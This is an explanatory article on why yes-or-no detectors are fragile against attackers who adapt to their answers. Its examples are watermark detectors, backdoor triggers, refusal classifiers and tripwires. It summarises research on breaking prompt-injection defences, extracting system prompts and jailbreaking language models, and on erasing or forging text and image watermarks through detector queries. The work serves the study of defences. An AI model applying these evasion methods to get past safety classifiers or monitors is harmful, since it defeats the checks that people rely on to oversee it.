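# Why one-bit safety signals are fragile against adaptive adversaries

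## What is a one-bit safety signal, and what is an adaptive adversary?

A one-bit safety signal has only two possible final values, such as present or absent, flagged or not flagged, or blocked or allowed. Producing it may take a lot of computation, but whoever acts on it gets only one of two answers. The detector is the procedure that reads an input and returns the answer. A query is one submitted input together with the answer returned.

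An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows what kind of defence is in use and chooses each step based on the defence's earlier answers. Digital watermarking researchers encountered this attacker early. In *Are you threatening me?*, Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014) considered attacks on an oracle, a detector that an attacker can query repeatedly without knowing how it works inside, and found them "extremely effective". The problem applies to any detector that answers everyone, because the attacker can query it too.

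### Four signals

A watermark is a pattern that software embeds in a picture, a recording or a text, too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a matching detector to find. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented it as a way to check whether online content came from Google's AI or from partners' tools. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) listed OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the companies whose marks the detector can read. A newspaper's picture editor who uploads a suspicious photograph mostly wants a yes-or-no answer about whether it carries a mark.

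A backdoor is behaviour deliberately hidden in a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that switches the behaviour on. For example, a road-sign reader might recognise every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker, which it misreads as speed limits. The sticker is either present or absent, and a defender who scans the model's inputs for such stickers also gets a yes or a no. The American standards agency, NIST (2025), lists planting a trigger among the ways an attacker can take control of a model. Owners can use the same mechanism legitimately. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes models that give agreed answers to chosen inputs so that an owner can later recognise a copy.

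Chatbot users encounter a refusal classifier when they ask for something and get a stock apology. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate detector checks the language model's input or output and a boilerplate refusal replaces whatever it flags.

A tripwire is something that no legitimate user should touch, set up to raise an alarm if anyone does. For example, a hospital might create a record for a fictitious patient. Nobody who treats real patients has a reason to open that record, so anyone who does is worth checking.

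All four produce one bit, but different people see it. The chatbot user learns at once whether the classifier blocked the request. The intruder who opens the false patient file may learn nothing, because the alarm goes off somewhere else. With a backdoor, the attacker chose the trigger and the defender doesn't know what it is.

### How a score becomes a yes or a no

Most of these answers are based on a number called the score. The detector answers yes when the score reaches a threshold. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) treats this as a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that the image has no watermark and rejects that assumption only when the score is too high to attribute to chance. The detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real watermark, or it can answer yes to an innocent input. The false positive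 rate is the share of innocent inputs that get a yes.

A toy watermark, based on the binomial test that Fernandez sets out, shows the trade-off. Software hides a secret pattern of 20 ones and zeros in an image, and the detector counts how many of the 20 match. In an unmarked image, each has a 50% chance of matching, so the image scores about 10. Suppose that in a marked image, each still has a 90% chance of matching after the image is compressed and resized online. That image scores about 18.

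| The detector answers yes at | Innocent images flagged | Marked images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more of 20 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 17 or more of 20 | 0.13% | 13% |
| 18 or more of 20 | 0.02% | 32% |
| 20 of 20 | about 1 in a million | 88% |

The watermark is the same in every row, but the threshold changes, and each reduction in false positives comes with more misses. Large platforms have to operate near the bottom of such a table, where false positives are rarest. Fernandez points out that at Facebook's scale, with billions of uploads a day, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would produce millions of false detections daily. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) fixes its false positive rate at one in a million.

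The threshold also determines how much an attacker must change an image to erase its mark. The attacker has to push the image just across the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the detector's answer changes. A typical marked image that scores 18 must lose four matches if the threshold is 15, but only two if it is 17. With a higher threshold, fewer unmarked images are flagged by mistake, but marks are easier to erase unless the designer makes the signal stronger.

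### Four meanings of "richer"

If one bit seems too little, a designer can make the signal richer, and the word covers four separate changes.

A more detailed answer helps attackers as well as honest users, and it doesn't change how strong the watermark is. Suppose a website that runs the toy detector reports "18 of 20" instead of "watermarked". An honest user can then tell a strong match from a borderline one. An attacker can alter one spot in the image and watch the count. If it drops to 17, the alteration weakened the match and is worth keeping. With a yes-or-no answer and a threshold of 17, scores of 18 and 17 both return "watermarked", so the attacker learns almost nothing from that edit.

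A watermark's payload is the message it carries beyond its presence, and a watermark with a payload is called multi-bit. *UniMark* (2026), a scheme for AI-generated images, gives user identifiers, timestamps and model version numbers as examples of payloads. A zero-bit watermark has no payload, so a detector can only find it present or absent.

That last name causes confusion, because some authors, including Barni and colleagues, call the same thing one-bit watermarking. They count the bits in the detector's answer, while authors who say "zero-bit" count the bits in the message. Li and colleagues explain the "zero" by noting that a detector for an N-bit message must decide whether there is a mark and, if so, which of 2^N messages it carries. That makes 2^N + 1 possible results, or two when N = 0. Furon, in *A constructive and unifying framework for zero-bit watermarking*, adds another reason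 for the name. Someone who communicates one bit sends a symbol whether the bit is 0 or 1, whereas an unmarked picture has no sender. A watermark with a one-bit payload would have three possible readings: no mark, a mark that carries 0, and a mark that carries 1. A zero-bit watermark has only two, mark or no mark, so it gives a one-bit signal.

A payload helps the defender trace where a file came from, but it doesn't necessarily make the mark easier to detect. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) compared several text watermarking schemes at a false positive rate of 1% and found that each detected fewer marked texts as the payload grew, with text quality and length held fixed.

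Designers can also keep the message as it is and spread the signal over more of the content. If the toy software marks 40 places instead of 20, with the same chances of a match at each, a threshold of 30 gives a false positive rate of 0.11% and misses only 0.15% of marked images. With 20 places, the comparable threshold of 17 misses 13%. A typical marked image now has 36 matches, and an attacker must spoil seven of them instead of two. The drawback is that the software disturbs twice as many places in the picture. Real text watermarks also become easier to detect as the text gets longer. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, detected 57.7% of marked texts from their first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 98.3% from the full texts, which averaged 360 tokens, with a false positive rate of one in a thousand both times.

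A watermark has limited capacity, so carrying more bits leaves less capacity for spreading each one. Gesny and Giboulot take Videoseal, an image watermark built to carry 256 bits, fix the message in advance and measure how closely an image matches it. All 256 positions then serve as evidence on a single question, whether the image is watermarked.

The remaining sense is more independent checks. A second detector, with its own secret pattern, could run beside the one with a threshold of 17, with an alarm raised when either detects its pattern. If their errors are unrelated, both miss an ordinary marked image 1.8% of the time, down from 13% with one detector, while false alarms roughly double to 0.26%. The benefit depends on the errors being unrelated, and an attacker looks for images that both detectors miss. If one kind of blurring ruins both patterns, the second check adds very little.

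So the more detailed answer gives the adversary information, while the other three changes could also help the defender. Experiments are needed to show whether they help against someone who is trying to defeat them.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much of the detector they can see. The least informed get no feedback and tamper blindly. Others see only the detector's yes-or-no answers, while those with score feedback also see its confidence. Attackers with full access have the detector itself and can calculate which change will lower the score fastest.

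Authors label these levels inconsistently, so it is safer to describe a level plainly than to rely on its label. NIST uses "black-box" for attackers who can do little more than send queries. It separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker receives confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker receives only the final label. Milis and colleagues use "black-box" to mean that the attacker receives only yes-or-no answers. Gesny and Giboulot reserve "oracle" for a substitute that an attacker uses when the real detector is out of reach.

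How much the level of detector feedback matters depends on the attack. Milis and colleagues tested a text watermark that uses one secret key to steer a language model's choice of words. An attacker who could replace up to a tenth of the words removed the watermark from 1.5% of texts with no feedback, 1.6% with yes-or-no answers, and 72.2% with a score for every token. Success at planting the watermark in human writing, so as to blame the model's provider for it, rose similarly, from 0.2% to 0.3% to 56.3%. But having another language model rephrase the whole text removed the watermark 70.4% of the time with no feedback, 81.4% with yes-or-no answers, and 99.9% with token scores, so hiding the detector protects little against this attack.

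Yes-or-no answers can give away more than the 1.6% in that experiment, where the attacker used them only to know when to stop. Decision-based attacks learn more from the answers by making one small change after another to trace the decision boundary. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but the attacker can keep querying. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says these attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

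### Why fixed tests mislead

Designers often test a defence by replaying a list of known attacks. A defence can pass such a test just by recognising the attacks on the list, and according to Nasr and colleagues, many designers also use known attacks while building the defence. The test only measures how well the defence handles past attackers who didn't know about it.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, using methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but more than 90% of the tuned attacks succeeded against most of them. Two of the defences guard against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) by marking or repeating the instructions the model should trust. Their attack success rates were as low as 1% on the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark, but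 rose above 95% for both when the attacks came from a search that adapted to the defence. For a third defence, which trained the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may look effective while attackers target only the model it protects, but fail once they also target the detector's score. The paper also notes that an attack sometimes fails because its search got stuck, which makes a weak defence look strong. Even when a defence survives an adaptive test, the result shows only that those attackers, using those methods, did not break it.

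High success rates don't show how hard a defence is to break. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know only whether a defence breaks. But difficulty matters a great deal to a defender who cannot build an unbreakable detector. Attacker cost is what success takes, whether in queries, money, time, detected attempts or damage to the content. A defence that falls after 50,000 queries is worth more than one that falls after five. The open question is which kinds of richness raise attacker cost, and by how much.

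## How much can an attacker learn from each yes-or-no answer?

An attacker learns less from a yes-or-no answer the more predictable it is, and learns nothing from a "no" they were already certain of. Information theory quantifies this and gives the minimum number of queries needed to work out a detector's secret.

### Measuring an answer in bits

Binary entropy measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no answer is. If the answer is yes with probability p, its entropy in bits is

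h(p) = −p·log2 p − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

The log2 of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log2 8 is 3. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that any two-valued answer can have.

| Chance that the answer is "yes" | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

If an attacker gets a "yes" only 1% of the time, each "yes" gives them 6.6 bits of information (log2 100). The other 99% of answers are "no" and give 0.014 bits each, so the average is only 0.08 bits per answer.

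The attacker wants to learn the secret behind the answer, so the relevant measure is mutual information, written I, which is the average number of bits by which an answer reduces uncertainty about a hidden quantity. It equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have for someone who already knew the secret. If a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, that remaining entropy is zero, and the mutual information equals the full entropy of the answer. If chance reverses one answer in ten, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so even an answer that is equally likely to be yes or no conveys only 0.53 bits.

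The toy watermark detector with a threshold of 17 returns yes for 0.13% of unmarked images. An attacker who submits unmarked images at random therefore gains about a seventieth of a bit per query. Inputs near the decision boundary, where either answer is plausible, yield far more information.

### Choosing the questions

Suppose a mail filter blocks every message that reaches a secret word limit, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The attacker sends a message of 500 words. If the filter blocks it, the limit is between 1 and 500; otherwise, it is between 501 and 1,000. Either way, 500 candidates remain, and the next message splits those in half. This procedure, called binary search, finds the limit in ten queries, as the number of candidates falls from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

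Another attacker might start with one word and add a word each time. The first answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being "blocked", so it carries about 0.01 bits of information. This attacker needs about 500 queries on average. Both attackers face the same filter and get the same kind of answer, so the difference in queries comes entirely from how they pick their messages.

If the filter also reported how far each message was from the limit, a single query would be enough. Without that number, the careful attacker needs nine more queries. Each additional query doubles the precision, so 20 queries can pick out one value in a million.

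Binary search works here because the filter uses a length cutoff, so one answer shows how it treats hundreds of message lengths. A password check has no such cutoff, so a wrong guess rules out only that one password.

### The minimum for any secret

Fano's inequality extends this reasoning to every possible attack. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) call it the oldest and arguably most versatile information-theoretic tool for proving what no algorithm can do.

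If a secret is equally likely to have any of K values, the attacker starts with log2 K bits of uncertainty. If each answer reveals at most I bits on average, N answers remove at most N·I bits, so at least log2 K − N·I bits remain.

Now let the attacker guess the secret, with a probability of error no higher than ε. Correcting the guess would take two pieces of information. One is whether the guess was right, which is worth at most 1 bit. The other matters only when the guess was wrong, and it is the true value, worth at most log2 K bits. The uncertainty that remains therefore cannot exceed 1 + ε·log2 K. Combining the two limits gives

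log2 K − N·I ≤ 1 + ε·log2 K

and, after rearranging,

N ≥ ((1 − ε)·log2 K − 1) / I

A 56-bit secret has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. For an attacker who accepts a 1% risk of error, the numerator of the formula is 0.99 × 56 − 1, or 54.4. If every answer carries a full bit, the attacker needs at least 55 queries. If every answer has only a 1% chance of being "yes", I is 0.08 and the minimum rises to about 680. So lopsided answers raise the minimum number of queries by a factor of about 12, provided the attacker cannot find inputs that produce more balanced answers.

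These figures are minimums, and a real attacker may need far more queries. If the 56-bit secret were a password and each query had to guess the whole password, the attacker could need tens of quadrillions of attempts. The minimum of 55 would still be correct but useless as an estimate.

The bound also assumes that the attacker wants the exact secret. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to guesses that only need to be within a set distance of the truth. An attacker who only needs to know the mail filter's limit to within five words has to distinguish 91 groups of 11 values, which takes seven queries instead of ten.

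### Evading a detector without learning its secret

Many attackers don't need to learn the secret. To get an image past a detector, for example, an attacker needs only one altered image that works, and the same alteration may work against many possible detectors.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) derives a minimum number of queries for this easier task. The attacker faces a two-class classifier, knows how its designer trained it, and has unlimited computing power, but has not seen the training examples. After some yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering inputs. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

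The proof works by counting the attacker's possible plans. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single plan works against. The attacker's chance of success is then at most 2^q·s, so the attacker needs at least log2((1 − κ)/s) queries to succeed with probability 1 − κ. For example, if no plan works against more than one in 1,000 of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs at least ten queries for a 99% chance of success.

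If one attack works against nearly all the detectors an attacker might face, the attacker may need no queries. Rephrasing a text to remove its watermark is close to such an attack, since it usually worked for Milis and colleagues even without feedback from the detector.

Głuch and Urbanke's examples show that even when classifiers return only one of two labels, the number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the shape of the decision boundary. In one example, the data are points on two parallel line segments, one for each class. If a classifier separates them with a straight line, an attacker can find that line with two binary searches, because two points determine a line. The number of training examples makes no difference. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example, which produces a jagged boundary. Knowing the boundary's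 shape in one place reveals little about its shape elsewhere, and Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples.

In another of their examples, the boundary is an ellipsoid in d dimensions. They argue that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect that an attack with about d² queries exists. If both are right, the minimum for 500 dimensions is between 500 and 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. These are synthetic problems, and calculating the minimum for a working safety classifier would be much harder.

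### How much language models give away

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) applied the same ideas to attacks on language models. They counted the queries each attack needed and estimated how many bits a model's reply carried about whether the attack had succeeded. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4.

The attackers had three tasks. The first was to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The second was jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce harmful text that it should refuse to write. The third was to recover a Wikibooks article from its title after the researchers had made the model forget it. Extracted or recovered text counted as a success if it closely matched the original, and an automatic safety classifier judged the jailbreaks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries.

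For each task the researchers compared four levels of disclosure:

- the text of the answer alone
- the answer and its logits, the numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token
- the answer and the model's visible reasoning
- the answer, the logits and the reasoning together

Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred when they also saw the logits, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning.

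Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated information per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 on this plot means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. For attacks that revised each request based on earlier replies, the fitted slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97, so extra disclosure helps an attacker who adapts. Attacks that kept paraphrasing the original request and ignored the replies had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, which suggests that they gain little from the extra information.

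The slope also stayed near −1 when the researchers made the models' output less random. The replies then carried less information about success, and attacks took more queries.

The results bear only indirectly on one-bit signals. Even at the lowest level of disclosure, the attacker read the whole reply, which can reveal far more than "blocked" or "allowed". The information figures are also estimates from a neural network trained to relate replies to outcomes, using methods that tend to underestimate the true amount. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. In one place it says that disclosing both logits and reasoning saves roughly a factor of ten, and in another that disclosing either saves a factor of ten to a hundred.

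### The headline theorem is wrong for two-valued secrets

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem meant to explain these results. According to the theorem, an attacker needs at least log2(1/ε)/I queries to reach an error rate of at most ε, whether the secret has two possible values or many.

A coin flip is a counterexample to the formula. Suppose the secret is heads or tails with equal probability, and the detector reports it truthfully. Each answer carries 1 bit, so the attacker knows the secret for certain after one query. But with ε at 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries, or seven in practice.

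The theorem fails with unreliable answers too. Suppose the detector reports the wrong side one time in ten, independently each time, so each answer carries 0.53 bits. The formula gives a minimum of 13 queries, but an attacker who asks five times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

One step of the proof is wrong. The proof starts correctly from Fano's inequality, by which N·I must be at least the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that can remain at an error rate of ε. The next step caps the remaining uncertainty at log2(1/ε), which is taken to show that N·I is at least log2(1/ε). The cap implies only that N·I is at least the initial uncertainty minus log2(1/ε). For the coin flip with ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 6.6, which is negative and so doesn't restrict the attacker. The correct minimum number of queries for a balanced two-valued secret is (1 − h(ε))/I. With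 truthful answers and the same ε, this is 0.92, so one query is enough.

Other researchers have already used the faulty version of the formula. *Spore* (2026), which presents an attack that extracts private information from language models, applies it unchanged to analyse the attack's efficiency.

The Fano bound still holds, and Kaneko and Baldwin also derive it for secrets with many possible values. For a 56-bit secret, it gives a minimum of 55 queries, while the headline formula gives seven, which is correct but weak. The measured relation also still holds as an observation about seven models. In both the Fano bound and the measured relation, the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information in each answer.

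### What hiding the score costs an attacker

Image classifiers allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can attack the same classifier with and without its scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker had to make the classifier assign a photograph to a particular wrong class without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range.

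| What the attacker saw | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label has 1,000 possible values, but this attacker mostly cares whether it is the chosen class, so it is almost a yes-or-no answer. Hiding every score multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. One commercial image filter charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would have cost less than $30 with all the scores and about $6,500 with labels alone.

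The label-only attack succeeded by rebuilding a kind of score. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to copies of an image and measured the share of copies for which the classifier still ranked the chosen class at the top. An image that keeps its label under noise probably lies well inside that class. Each estimate takes many queries, and even with 100 noisy copies, the estimated share can easily be off by five percentage points.

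An attacker trying to copy a classifier also learns more from a confidence value than from a label. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a confidence value. Each confidence value gives the attacker an equation in the unknown weights and constant. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries usually suffice. A label reveals only which side of the boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary.

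Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that copying a two-class model from labels alone took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with confidence values. For models with more classes, it took 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as with confidence values. A rougher copy of a two-class model, which agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, took 827 label-only queries.

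Rounding confidence scores gave little protection. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the scores of the models with more classes to four or five decimal places, the attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it was still far more effective than one using labels alone.

How many extra queries an attacker needs when it sees only labels also depends on the algorithm. An early label-only method, Boundary Attack, tries small random changes and discards those that fail. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes a method that finds the decision boundary by binary search, tests many small changes there, and combines all the answers, including the failures, to estimate which direction leads across. On small images, it achieved the same success rate with 1,000 queries as Boundary Attack did with 20,000.

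On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Chen and colleagues needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the results of attackers with full access to the classifier. On the larger ImageNet photographs, 25,000 queries were not enough when the attacker had to make the classifier choose a particular class. The 2018 figure of 2.7 million queries was therefore partly due to an early, inefficient method.

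Attackers can also get information from outside the detector. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks, some using scores and others only labels. In both groups, the best attacks used a surrogate, which is the attacker's own model that resembles the target. The attacker can use it to find promising changes before submitting anything, and the target's owner can't prevent this by giving less information in each answer.

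### Why the narrow answer is not the weakness

A detector needs at least two possible answers to be useful, because an answer that never varies gives no information to honest users or attackers. A bare yes or no is therefore the least informative output a working detector can give. If a detector that returns only yes or no is fragile, something other than its narrow output must be the cause.

Attacks that use only a model's labels can expose weaknesses that better-informed attacks miss. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) tested several defences with record reported accuracy on manipulated images. One defence's accuracy was as much as 28% lower under the label-only attack than under a popular attack with full access to the model. Some defences disrupt the calculations that full access allows but leave the decision boundary within reach.

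The same attack can succeed far more often against one classifier than another, even when both return only the top label. In *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has 5,000 queries to make the classifier output a particular wrong class. The attack succeeded on 81% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but on 5.7% against two classifiers of the same design trained to resist such attacks. Distance from the decision boundary is a likely reason, since *BlackboxBench* found that images far from the boundary took the most queries to attack.

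The attacker's success also depends on what data they already have. On ImageNet, where Yuan and colleagues allowed larger changes to the image, the success rate rose from 40.2% when the attacker started with one example photograph of the target class to 77.4% with 30, although the attacker made no more queries and each answer contained no more information.

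## How can repeated checks reveal what a watermark detector looks for?

Many early watermark detectors have a flat decision boundary, like the straight line in Głuch and Urbanke's example but in thousands of dimensions. Researchers have known how to exploit such boundaries since the 1990s.

### One secret direction

A correlation detector treats an image as a list of n numbers, x, such as the brightness of each pixel. The watermark is a secret list of the same length, w. The detector multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w and adds up the products. This sum, written w·x, is the score, and the detector reports "present" when it exceeds the threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to it.

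In a small example, an image has three numbers, w is (4, 2, −1), and the threshold is 10. The attacker has a marked image, (3, 4, 2). It scores 12 + 8 − 2 = 18, but the attacker sees only the word "present". The attacker changes one number at a time, keeping the other two fixed, and uses binary search to find where the answer flips.

| Number changed | Where the answer flips | 1 ÷ change |
|---|---|---|
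| First | down by 2 | 1/2 |
| Second | down by 4 | 1/4 |
| Third | up by 8 | −1/8 |

Each of these changes lowers the score by the same 8 points, so a number with a large weight needs only a small change. The last column gives the weights in the ratio 4 to 2 to −1, so the attacker learns the direction of w without seeing any scores.

Ten queries locate each flip to about one part in a thousand, so three numbers take 30 queries and 10,000 numbers take 100,000. The number of queries grows in proportion to n. If an attacker had to guess all of w at once, like a password, the number of possible guesses would grow exponentially with n. Even if every weight were either +1 or −1, 100 weights would allow about 10^30 patterns.

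The attack works because the attacker can test each weight separately near the boundary. Far from the boundary, at (3, 4, 2), changing any one number by 1 leaves the score between 14 and 22, so the answer is always "present". If the attacker first lowers the first number to 1.1, the score drops to 10.4. Raising the first or second number by 1 still gives "present", but raising the third gives "absent", so its weight must be negative. One query per number now reveals the sign of every weight. The signs alone, (1, 1, −1), give a direction within about 28 degrees of w.

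An attacker who knows w can move the image straight towards the boundary. In the three-dimensional example, this route has length 1.75, only slightly shorter than the change of 2 needed when altering only the first number. But if all n weights are the same size, the direct route is √n times shorter than changing one number, or 100 times shorter for an image of 10,000 numbers.

### The sensitivity attack

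This method is called the sensitivity attack, and Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, credits Cox and Linnartz with introducing it. At the time, electronics companies were considering putting copy-protection detectors in home players, whose owners could query them as often as they liked. Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, describe the conflict between letting machines everywhere detect the mark and letting only someone who knows a secret remove it cleanly.

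In *New sensitivity analysis attack*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges on the watermark and presented a faster one that needs "at most n+1 operations". An operation here can hardly be a single yes-or-no answer, because n+1 answers would give only about one bit per weight, enough for its sign but not its size. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin count test signals and queries separately. The attacker prepares L test signals and queries the detector K times for each, making K × L queries. If an operation means one test signal, an image with n = 10,000 numbers takes about 10,000 operations, which at ten queries per signal requires about 100,000 answers.

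Either way, the number of tries grows linearly with N. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006) reports this for the simple correlation detector and a wide class of others. *Watermarking security part I* gives about N² tries instead of N for the asymmetric schemes known at the time, which use different keys for marking and detection.

A designer can also choose a scoring formula that leaks less. El Choubassi and Moulin worked through an image example in which the most accurate formula gave the attacker 3,183 units of Fisher information per measurement. Fisher information limits how precisely anyone can estimate a weight, and halving it doubles the number of measurements needed. Another formula cut the figure to about 412, so the attacker would need nearly eight times as many measurements, while the rate at which the detector's errors shrink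 with image size fell by only about 6%. The change multiplies the number of measurements by a constant, but that number still grows linearly.

### A public test

In December 2005 a European research network, ECRYPT, opened a contest called Break Our Watermarking System, or BOWS. The organisers posted three watermarked greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels and put a detector online. Contestants had to remove the watermark from all three while keeping the image quality above 30 decibels (dB). A higher figure means less damage, and each additional 20 dB means the changes are ten times smaller. At 30 dB, each pixel's brightness has typically changed by about 8 steps out of 255.

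The organisers kept the algorithm secret for the first three months. The winners of that phase describe their approach in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007). Before attacking the mark, they worked out the detector's design by submitting images so badly damaged that no mark should have survived. The detector still found the mark in one unrecognisable image, so they knew it relied only on features the damage had spared. A surprising "yes" like this provides many bits of information, and the team needed only dozens of queries to identify the design. They finished with an average image quality of 39.22 dB, or changes of about 2.8 brightness steps.

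Craver and colleagues later automated part of this work. They estimated the threshold of their own test detector with about 1,000 queries. An attacker can use such estimates to calculate a false positive rate as low as 2 in 10^33, which is too low to measure by submitting unwatermarked images.

The organisers then published the algorithm and ran the contest for another three months. Westfeld won this phase with a sensitivity attack, although his first attempt failed. He tested 4,096 coefficients, numbers that describe patterns of light and dark in small blocks of the image. For 308 of them, the mark disappeared whether he raised or lowered the value, which cannot happen at a flat boundary. He suspected that the detector's decoding step was blurring the boundary, much as designers had proposed doing on purpose. He had to find a better starting point before the attack could remove the mark.

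After about 100,000 queries per image, Westfeld reached an average of 58.07 dB, or changes of about 0.3 brightness steps. Removing the same mark with random noise took a standard deviation of 26 to 37 steps, roughly a hundred times more, because random noise spreads over every direction and few of them matter to the detector. The mark had also survived when he darkened the pictures until they contained only four shades of grey, so it was extremely robust unless the damage was chosen using the detector's answers.

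The contest server first allowed 40 requests a day from each internet address. At that rate, 100,000 queries would have taken nearly seven years. The organisers raised the limit to 5,000 in January and later lowered it to 3,000.

### Two fields, one attack

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, pointed out that watermarking and machine learning researchers had been developing the same attacks without noticing. A watermark detector is a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked. Removing a mark with the smallest possible change is the same mathematical problem as making a classifier mislabel an image, and estimating the watermark corresponds to copying the classifier. The label-only attacks by Tramèr and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are closely related to the sensitivity attack.

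Ideas from machine learning can also help defend watermarks. Quiring and colleagues used one to exploit the fact that many of the images a sensitivity attack submits look nothing like real photographs. Their detector answers at random when an image is too unlike ordinary edits of the original, such as compressed or brightened copies. In tests on 50 photographs, the mark survived a leading attack when they tuned this check well. The attack worked again when the check was looser, and they warn that an attacker could exploit the boundary of a very strict check.

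The same problem affects watermarks in program code, which may consist of choices between equivalent ways of writing a line. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, note that a typical file has only 10 to 30 places to alter, and that the number of queries an attacker needs is proportional to the number of those places. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a mark without learning the key, would not prevent this, because the attacker learns from the detector's answer and the proof still reveals that answer.

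### Broken Arrows against neural watermarks

Modern image watermarks might be harder to attack because they use neural networks, whose boundaries are far from flat. Gesny and Giboulot tested this in May 2026 by comparing two neural schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, which Furon and Bas published in 2008.

Broken Arrows extracts about 60,000 coefficients from an image and uses secret directions to reduce them to 128 numbers. The detector reports a watermark if the result falls inside any of 50 secret cones. To mark an image, the software changes it so that the result falls as deep as possible inside the nearest cone. Furon and Bas also cut small notches into the boundary to stop attackers from moving along it at random, an attack Craver and colleagues had used on other detectors.

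For a fair comparison, Gesny and Giboulot used all three schemes as zero-bit watermarks with the same false positive rate. They also scaled each mark to the same strength, 42 dB, which changes pixels by about two brightness steps. They marked 200 photographs and tried to erase the marks at four levels of access.

| What the attacker had | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full access | Neural marks fell to changes of about a quarter of a step. Broken Arrows took about 2.5 steps, even with its key disclosed |
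| 2,000 yes-or-no answers | Erasing every mark took changes over five times larger for Broken Arrows |
| A substitute for the detector | Broken Arrows held best against light changes, Videoseal against heavy ones |
| No feedback | All three held until changes reached about 8 steps, and Videoseal did slightly better than Broken Arrows |

The newer schemes are almost no better than Broken Arrows, a 2008 design, against an attacker with no feedback, and much worse against one who gets yes-or-no answers from the detector. Gesny and Giboulot attribute the worse result to blind spots, small regions where a neural detector fails because its training examples did not cover them. A marked image usually has a blind spot nearby. The cones that Broken Arrows uses for detection have no such gaps, so an attacker must move the image all the way out of the cone.

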